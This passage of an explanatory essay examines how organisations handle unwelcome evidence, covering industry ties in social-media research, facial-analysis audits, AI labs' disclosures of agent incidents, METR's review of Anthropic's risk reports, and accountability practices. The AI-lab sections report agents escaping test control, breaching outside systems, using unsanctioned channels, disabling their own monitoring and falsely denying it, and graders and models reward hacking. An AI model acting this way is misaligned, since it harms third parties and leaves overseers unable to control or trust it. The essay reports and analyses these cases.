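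However, public records miss many ties. The researchers checked editors' CVs and found that the public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Consulting fees, share ownership and unrestricted gifts are even harder to trace. The count of people with ties is therefore probably too low, even though the definition of a tie is broad.

Only 21% of the authors had a tie, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Companies may help scientists become prominent, or they may seek out scientists who already are, and the study cannot show which.

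### How selection can skew a field of honest scientists

All of this could happen without any scientist reasoning badly. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods or interests already suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. The toxicologists may have sorted themselves in a similar way, by choosing employers according to how dangerous they thought chemicals were, but in industrial selection the company chooses the scientists.

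Suppose 100 scientists study social media. Fifty run short experiments, which tend to find small effects, and fifty study changes over many years and tend to find large ones. Each publishes one paper a year, so the literature splits evenly. A company then gives money and data to 20 of those who run short experiments, and each of them now publishes three papers a year. The field now produces 90 papers a year reporting small effects and 50 reporting large ones, so the reassuring share of the literature has risen from 50% to 64%. Nobody has changed a result or a belief, so the 20 would be truthful in saying that the company did not influence their findings.

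The skew can grow, because scientists who publish more tend to become editors and reviewers, who help decide which other papers journals accept. A disclosure statement alone cannot fix the problem, because readers learn from it who paid for a study but not which studies the company declined to support.

Selection can also work through topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 papers in their study into five groups by the earlier work each one cited. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, the study of how networks and platforms behave as systems. This pattern may reflect the companies' preferences, since research on sharing misinformation draws attention to users' mistakes, while research on platform dynamics draws attention to the product's design. Tesla's emphasis on inattentive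 drivers similarly draws attention to users' mistakes.

But there are more ordinary explanations. Scientists can use mathematical models to study how networks behave without a company's help, whereas they often need that help to run a large experiment on real users. And in research on mental health, the topic of the lawsuits, the share of papers with ties was about as expected from the field as a whole. The study therefore gives no reason to think the companies steered scientists towards or away from that subject in particular.

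The study did not compare the conclusions of papers with and without industry ties, which is its biggest gap. In medicine and tobacco research, industry-funded studies have tended to reach conclusions that favor the industry. The same may be true of social media, but a count of ties cannot establish it. A useful next step would be to compare the results of scientists with and without ties on a single question, such as whether leaving Instagram improves mood.

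### Applying the checks to the scientists

Without that comparison, there is no good test of whether scientists with ties hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. The evidence on contrary knowledge is a little better, because authors know who has funded them. Some may have left out a tie deliberately, but the pattern of disclosure doesn't look like concealment. Authors with ten years of funding or collaboration disclosed their ties slightly more often than those with one year, whereas people with something to hide would presumably have disclosed them less often. Authors also disclosed different kinds of ties at similar rates. It seems more likely that social media researchers are lax about disclosure, and that many don't consider an old collaboration a competing interest.

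Here identity may matter more than money. Scientists tend to see independence as part of doing their job well, so suggesting that a company has influenced them threatens their professional identity. That gives them a reason to conclude that their own ties are harmless and not worth mentioning. This explanation is a guess, since nobody asked the authors why they left their ties out.

Editors' decisions give a hint of how group membership affects the treatment of papers. Editors are supposed to avoid handling papers by their recent co-authors. Of the papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11% (about six papers) came from such co-authors, while editors without ties handled no papers by recent co-authors. But six is a small number, and well-connected editors have more co-authors, so they will face this conflict more often whatever their loyalties.

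Few people who understand the field are disinterested, but Michael Wagner, a communication researcher, comes close. He was an independent observer of the project in which academics and Meta's staff studied the 2020 election. He judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta controlled the data and decided what the academics could study. His verdict fits the idea of selection well, since he criticized the arrangement without faulting the scientists' honesty.

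Bak-Coleman and colleagues have interests too, since scientists without industry ties compete with well-funded rivals for space in the same journals and would gain if editors began to favour independent work. The team declared its own links, including a Meta grant that listed one member as senior staff, though he received none of the money. It has not released its data, saying that readers could identify the scientists involved. Withholding the data protects those scientists from public accusation but also prevents them from checking whether the team has classified them correctly.

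## AI laboratories explaining their own incidents

Boeing, Cruise and Meta each faced a different accusation, so it is hard to know how another company would have answered the same one. In 2018 and 2019, researchers made nearly the same accusation against several companies about the same kind of product, and the companies responded differently.

### One finding, several companies

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that guess people's gender from photographs. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, and each misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

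| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft and IBM publicly acknowledged the problem and released new versions. Megvii seems to have made no public reply, yet it cut its error rate more than IBM did, so a company's public response can be a poor guide to what its engineers do. IBM also ran its own test on photographs it had collected itself and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, much lower than the rate the auditors found.

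Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, were still making about as many mistakes in 2018 as the three audited companies had made before that audit. This suggests that the publicity, and not advancing technology alone, helped the three improve, although five companies are too few to be sure.

In January 2019, Amazon executive Matt Wood disputed the method, saying that the researchers had tested an outdated version and that guessing gender is different from recognising a particular face. He also said they had ignored the 99% confidence setting that Amazon recommended to police. The first two objections were fair but limited. The researchers never claimed to test whether the software could recognise particular people, and the 99% setting was meant for that task. Amazon said its own tests of a newer version had found no significant gap.

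Dozens of researchers, including a former Amazon scientist, signed a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police. That December, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a study of face recognition programs from 99 developers. Most of the programs made more false matches for some racial groups than for others. Amazon had not submitted its software. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. The protests probably influenced these decisions more than the audits did.

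Amazon's reaction could reflect loyalty, but its commercial position also differed from Microsoft's and IBM's. It was already arguing with civil liberties groups about police use of the software, and accepting the finding would have strengthened their case. Microsoft and IBM could treat the same finding as an engineering problem with a known remedy, more varied training photographs. Group membership may also have affected Microsoft's response, since Gebru was working there when the first paper came out. But IBM responded just as readily to critics from outside the company.

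### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Outsiders can rarely check an AI laboratory's account of a misbehaving agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), because the laboratory holds the logs. The face analysis companies' claims were easier to check, since a researcher could test them with a set of photographs.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misalignment, in which a model does something its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. The journalist Emily Forlini (2026) covered the first six reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, most from May or June. The cases include agents getting past access controls and using resources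 that nobody had given them.

OpenAI was often slow to discover its own incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four cases added in October had happened in June, and that the company learned of three of them only in August or September. In one case, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade the agent's work did not consistently mark the misconduct as a problem. In another, from October, a grading model tried to submit fraudulent reports. A laboratory that relies on such graders may sincerely believe that nothing has gone wrong.

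*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay could mean that OpenAI didn't know about the breach, or that it knew and waited. These explanations call for different remedies. Telling them apart depends on when someone at OpenAI first understood what had happened, which the dates of the breach and the notification don't show.

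The evidence is better on what OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. They decided the test did not need to stop, and OpenAI halted it 22 days later, on 19 July.

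As with the engineers' emails at Boeing, people inside the company had the important facts before the harm occurred. The objection that a warning may stand out only after the disaster applies here too. To judge whether the on-call staff demanded too much evidence before stopping a test, an investigator would need to know how many alerts they received and how often they stopped anything.

These damaging facts come mainly from OpenAI's own report on the breach, in which the company called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI published it on 26 August alongside reports by two independent firms, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that the company had still not disclosed everything. A company concerned only with its reputation could have left out the June alert, since few outsiders would have known to ask about it.

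### Persistence as an explanation

OpenAI has often attributed its agents' misconduct to their persistence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The company explained that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

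OpenAI also concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its long-standing strategy of releasing systems gradually and learning from the problems. Limited use did reveal the failures, which gives this conclusion some support. But releases can't test the strategy if both good and bad outcomes count in its favor. To test it, OpenAI would need to say in advance what kind of failure would count against it.

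The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing the model and describing the problem in detail, but he doubted that the new safeguards dealt with its cause. He thought that a model that gets around its instructions to finish a task is fundamentally misaligned, and that better monitoring treats only the symptoms.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

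The word "benign" sounds defensive. It suggests that the agents were merely trying too hard, and persistence is a quality OpenAI deliberately develops and sells. A more worrying possibility is that the agents had learned to avoid being watched. OpenAI had been using the more comfortable explanation since July, so it was readily available when new cases appeared.

People reasoning towards a comfortable conclusion usually stop once the justification looks good enough to show others. OpenAI offered a comfortable explanation and then admitted that it was not good enough. Lawyers and press officers have little reason to add such an admission. On balance, OpenAI's account looks more like candour than defence, although the company's first guess was still favourable to itself.

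Further tests could separate the two explanations. If persistence is the cause, agents should interfere with monitoring mainly when it keeps them from finishing the task. If they interfere even when it isn't in their way, the explanation fails. The false denial is harder to interpret. An agent might deny what it did because admitting it would get the work undone, or because it had learned that denials go unpunished. If more cases appear that persistence can't explain, and OpenAI keeps calling them benign, its position will start to resemble that of the engineer who gives every test report the same low weight.

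Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers for years, proposed a less flattering cause. In a September essay that Forlini quotes, he argued that OpenAI's automated graders had probably rewarded cheating during training whenever they failed to detect it, making the agents more likely to cheat again. OpenAI does not seem to have resisted this idea. Its own report on the Hugging Face breach listed four causes, including reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI also says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning, the part of training that relies on such scores.

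### The misuse defence in court

OpenAI explains incidents very differently when it is a defendant. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him. In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company pointed out that its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

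Like Tesla's explanation, this one attributes the harm to the person using the product. It is harder to defend, because Tesla could at least say that a licensed adult had agreed to watch the road. A distressed teenager is the kind of user who will not follow the terms of service, and a warning repeated 100 times is some evidence that it was not working.

But the filing is very weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believes. A defendant who leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to use it later, so lawyers list every defence that might apply, even if some are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's lawyers would have pleaded misuse whether its engineers privately blamed the boy, the model or nobody.

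OpenAI was more informative on the day the Raines sued, when it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The company was attributing some of the danger to its own product. Its statement is also hard to reconcile with the word "unforeseeable", since a company that builds safeguards for people in distress evidently foresaw that they would use the product.

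An earlier episode shows more directly how OpenAI weighed unwelcome evidence. In April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. Managers went ahead because the measured results and a trial with users looked good, which the company later called the wrong decision. Their preference for the welcome numbers over the testers' impressions could be motivated reasoning, or just the common engineering habit of trusting what one can measure. In either case, OpenAI described the error itself, outside the courtroom, and did not blame its users.

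### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported three incidents similar to OpenAI's on 30 July 2026. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, though Anthropic could have blamed the outside firm. The faults it names are a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task and "motivated reasoning", by which the company means the models' reasoning, not its staff's.

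The outside firm's mistake could not have been a complete explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

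Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for such incidents was incomplete. Staff had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed some that also involved internet access. They found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

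Missing some files is an ordinary mistake, and Anthropic probably believed in July that it had found everything. The staff corrected the mistake because they had to prepare their records for someone outside the company.

### What METR made of Anthropic's self-assessments

Anthropic also publishes long reports on how dangerous its own models are. METR has reviewed several of them, so readers can compare the laboratory's judgment of itself with an evaluator's judgment of much the same evidence.

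METR (2026) began in May by reviewing the February report's argument about automated research, the danger that AI might speed up its own development beyond human control. METR found Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported and expected a revised version. Anthropic published a second report in August. *Risk Report* (2026) includes a list of limitations and Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. METR published three documents in response to the report and the data behind it.

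| METR document | Anthropic's position | METR's judgment | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Risk of catastrophic harm was low in July | Probably right, but the evidence was far from adequate | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Automated research review, 5 November | Risk was low, and AI had not yet doubled the speed of research | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold | Could redact non-public information |
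| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Same as above | Progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

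METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them, but the omissions made the public version more reassuring than the internal one.

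The November documents concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and if AI automation is plausibly the cause. Anthropic writes this threshold, revised it in July, and judges whether its own models have crossed it.

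Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

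The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR's main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's estimate was similarly uncertain, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was a little under half, and the August wording conveyed little of that uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff had written down the less comfortable possibility, so this doesn't look like self-deception. In informal polls that October, staff estimated that the best model available inside the company had made their own work about twelve times as fast. METR gave these polls little weight, and they do not mean that the models were improving 12 times as fast. But staff who gave such estimates were not denying that AI was speeding them up. Caution, commercial secrecy or a wish not to trigger the policy early explains the gap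 between the two versions of the report better than loyalty distorting what staff believed.

Anthropic may have preferred either answer. Crossing the threshold suggests danger, which is unwelcome to a company that calls itself careful. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating.

The evidence for a doubling is also less solid than headlines implied. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as a roughly twofold increase in the speed of Anthropic's AI development over a year, but omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. According to Brinsa, the METR team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or of 3. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic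 had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. An honest person at Anthropic could have concluded from this evidence in August that the threshold had not yet been reached.

### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

The public cannot settle the disagreement because it has not seen most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the evaluators described every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

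Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want details of how to speed up research, but the redactions may also have protected the company's reputation. To find out, someone would have to check whether Anthropic removed flattering and unflattering details equally often. METR could in principle do this, because it has seen both versions.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy, replied in a public post, quoted by Brinsa, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. Amazon, by contrast, told its auditors that they had measured the wrong thing.

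Anthropic also changed its formal position. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after the assessment, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore accepted the conclusion without accepting that its August judgment had been wrong. Its lawyers may have pressed for the change, because companies can be liable for misleading investors.

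METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would have to step aside from an audit.

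Friendship could make an evaluator's criticism gentler, but METR still published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. Its staff may also lean toward harsher criticism, since many people who evaluate AI for a living chose the work because they were already worried about AI. The redactions are the bigger problem. METR wrote that they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest of the evidence.

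### Confessions and warnings

Both laboratories have published information that a purely defensive company would hide. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and revealed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other mistakes that the company disclosed, including a case where agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. These admissions are strong evidence that loyalty does not completely stop these companies from recognising their faults.

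The number of admissions is much less informative. Suppose one laboratory has 40 incidents and detects 30, another has 100 and detects 10, and both publish every incident they detect. The second appears three times safer, although it had more than twice as many incidents and was just as honest. OpenAI's 19 cases may mean that its agents behave unusually badly, or that the company has started looking harder for incidents.

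Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because unreleased models were showing signs of misalignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, "I think it is a good time to slow down." Such a delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than a speech.

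But people can warn about AI in general and still be defensive about their own part in it. Saying that advanced AI is dangerous blames no particular team, and it may even flatter the people who build it by implying that their work is enormously powerful. For some employees, worrying about AI is part of their professional identity. It is much harder to say that a named team saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's willingness to publish such admissions is therefore more reassuring than the signatures.

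### What the four checks can establish so far

The public record is strongest on whether laboratories knew things that contradicted their explanations. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board weeks before the breach, and Anthropic's public report left out a doubt that appeared in its private report. In the Medicare case, however, the record does not establish who knew about the breach between June and September.

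Little is known about whether AI laboratories hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. A faulty grader or badly configured test can also make a model look safe, so checking for this bias would require comparing how often engineers investigate reassuring results with how often they investigate alarming ones. No laboratory publishes this comparison. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The lack of an agreed standard makes it difficult to show that anyone has departed from one.

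There is also little evidence on whether laboratories respond differently to the same criticism when it comes from insiders rather than outsiders. Anthropic answered METR respectfully, and OpenAI changed its grading in ways consistent with Bengio's criticism. But a comparison requires records of employees raising the same concerns internally, and those remain private. It is unclear who counts as an outsider when employees of rival laboratories sign one statement alongside their chief executives.

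METR and AISI come closest to being disinterested investigators, but neither is as independent as the NTSB is in aviation. METR works under agreements with the companies it evaluates. AISI is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and the Claude incidents it describes happened during its own test, in which it had chosen to leave the internet connected.

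## Practices inside an organisation that make unwelcome evidence count

In most of these cases, someone inside the organisation had the unwelcome evidence before any investigator did. Boeing's engineers knew about the slow test pilot, and OpenAI's on-call staff had seen the alert. Organisations use several practices meant to stop people from explaining such evidence away. Psychologists have tested some of these practices fairly well, but the main support for others is the reputation of the companies that use them.

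### Having to explain one's reasoning

Someone who will have to justify a judgment has a reason to look for flaws in it first. In Kunda's account, people stop searching once they have a justification that looks good enough, and expecting close questioning should keep them searching longer. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they answer for how it turned out.

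The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reviewed research on accountability with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they can adopt them, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they said. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting of advertising professionals in which accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was accurate. An engineer whose manager obviously wants to launch faces much the same pressure.

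*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Process accountability did better on simple tasks (an effect size of 0.96) and outcome accountability did better on complex ones (0.48). This is discouraging for process accountability, since investigating a failure in a complicated machine is presumably a complex task. But the results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and the raters classed generating new product ideas as simple, so the distinction between simple and complex tasks is doubtful.

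The best-known result in favour of process accountability has also failed to replicate. In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw found that people who had to answer for their process were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing investment. A 2021 replication with two experiments found no such effect. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (2023), Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt also ran two experiments and found that neither kind of accountability changed people's aversion to losses.

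If an organisation judges engineers by outcomes, a team that ships a very rare fault will look right for a long time, a problem that short experiments don't capture. Someone therefore has to examine the team's reasoning before the outcome is known. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers warn that such examinations can become rituals for deflecting critics. Boeing's chief project engineer came close to this when he defended the MAX by pointing to the process that had certified it. Tetlock and Mellers also describe how people game outcomes, as when managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose, changed the timing of shipments to raise earnings.

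### Real and appointed dissenters

When everyone in a meeting wants the same conclusion, nobody looks very hard for evidence against it, so many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works, and describes her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In one experiment, groups of four used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. Real participants favoured a low sum, while a scripted group member argued for a high one. Participants who thought the dissenter was sincere considered both sides. Those who knew the experimenter had assigned the dissenting role read the same arguments but came up with more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested advocates whose real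 views the group knew. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned position did less good than a dissenter nobody had appointed. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to change position.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found that, among 201 employees and managers, real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information.

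*Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) gives an idea of how much real dissent can help. Students in groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. One was clearly the best when all the information was considered, but the researchers divided the information so that each student saw all of that candidate's weaknesses and fewer than half of the strengths. For the other three candidates, each student saw all the strengths and only a third of the weaknesses.

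| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They favoured different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| One member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The middle row is the most interesting because the dissenters there were wrong too. Their disagreement seems to have helped by making the groups talk for longer and share more of what they knew, although the difference from the top row was only just statistically significant. The researchers also couldn't assign students to the groups entirely at random, because each group's makeup depended on which candidates the students preferred.

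A devil's advocate may still be better than having no dissenter. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups solving a murder mystery did much better with an appointed advocate than without one. Nemeth compared advocates with sincere dissenters, so the two findings are compatible. An organisation that wants dissent should first look for people who already disagree, and appoint an advocate only if it can't find any.

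People who dissent in laboratory experiments don't risk their careers, and their groups have nothing to lose by listening. The Boeing engineers who asked about a faulty sensor were presumably sincere, but their colleagues gave them a confident answer and kept the design. Dissent would have done more good if someone had been required to check the answer against how the software worked.

### Making errors safe to report

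These practices help only if the evidence reaches the meeting. Psychological safety is a shared belief within a team that its members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without suffering for it. The idea owes much to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study of eight hospital units. Edmondson expected better-led units to make fewer drug errors, but she found that units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager had higher rates of detected errors.

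Edmondson argues that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, she thinks willingness may matter more. A colleague who did not know the error rates visited the units and found that staff discussed mistakes far more openly in some than in others. The study covered only eight units, but later evidence is consistent with her explanation. *A study of error reporting by nurses* (Munn, Lynn and Knafl, 2023) surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers and linked speaking up to psychological safety and to leaders who invite contributions, though a survey like this can't show which came first.

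Managers can easily undo the benefit of internal reporting by treating a fall in reports as success, since the quickest way to get fewer reports is to frighten people into silence. Open discussion among staff isn't enough on its own. Within hours of the crash, Cruise's employees were openly discussing the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but the company's leaders left their statement to reporters unchanged.

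### Deciding in advance what would count as a fault

People who already know a result can adjust their standards to suit it. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) showed this in *Constructed Criteria*, where participants chose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. They gave more weight to street experience when the man was streetwise, and to education when he was well educated. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to criteria before learning the candidates' sex.

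Medical researchers now routinely register what a trial will measure before it starts. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed, including the quality of the treatments that new ones were compared with, but the drop is hard to explain unless researchers also lost some freedom to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

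Suppose a team is about to launch driverless cars in a new city. It decides in advance to compare them with human drivers on the same streets, who have four injury crashes per million miles. It will count every crash in which its car may have played a part, and engineers from another team will settle the doubtful cases. Its stopping rule compares two hypotheses: that the cars are as safe as human drivers, and that they are twice as dangerous. The team will suspend the service once the record is at least four times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, a likelihood ratio of 4.

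After 500,000 miles, the cars have had three injury crashes, while human drivers would have had two on average. Then a cyclist falls beside one of the cars and breaks her wrist. The car had braked sharply, but no camera shows whether it touched her or startled her.

| Crashes counted in 500,000 miles | Probability if as safe as humans | Probability if twice as dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
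| 3 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 19.5% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 15.6% | 4.3 |

The engineers from the other team can't rule out that the car played a part, so the crash counts. Each crash that counts doubles the ratio, so this one raises it from 1.1 to 2.2. The service continues, but one more crash soon afterwards would stop it. If the cars' own developers had made the decision without a rule, they could have called the fall a cycling accident and kept the ratio at 1.1, halving the evidence against the cars.

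The rule has drawbacks. Police records of human drivers probably miss many falls like this one, so the comparison is biased slightly against the cars. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers could also trigger the rule by chance, with a probability of up to one in four if it drives indefinitely. The team might reasonably choose a higher threshold, but it should do so before it has any crashes to explain. It also needs a list of behaviours that count as faults regardless of the overall record, such as driving on after hitting something unidentified.

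Criteria written in advance fail when nobody imagines the hazard. Some of Cruise's staff thought it unrealistic to track a pedestrian through an accident like theirs, so they probably wouldn't have written a rule about it. People also write lenient criteria or quietly change them. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had misreported what they set out to measure. A team should therefore give its criteria to someone outside who will notice any changes.

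### Reviews that assign no blame

Many software companies hold a blameless review after a serious failure. Allspaw (2012), then a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for these reviews in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, on the grounds that engineers who expect punishment leave out details their colleagues need to prevent a repeat. In his reviews, the people involved explained why their actions had seemed sensible at the time, and were promised that they could do so without punishment. This should give people less reason to protect themselves while they are still giving their accounts.

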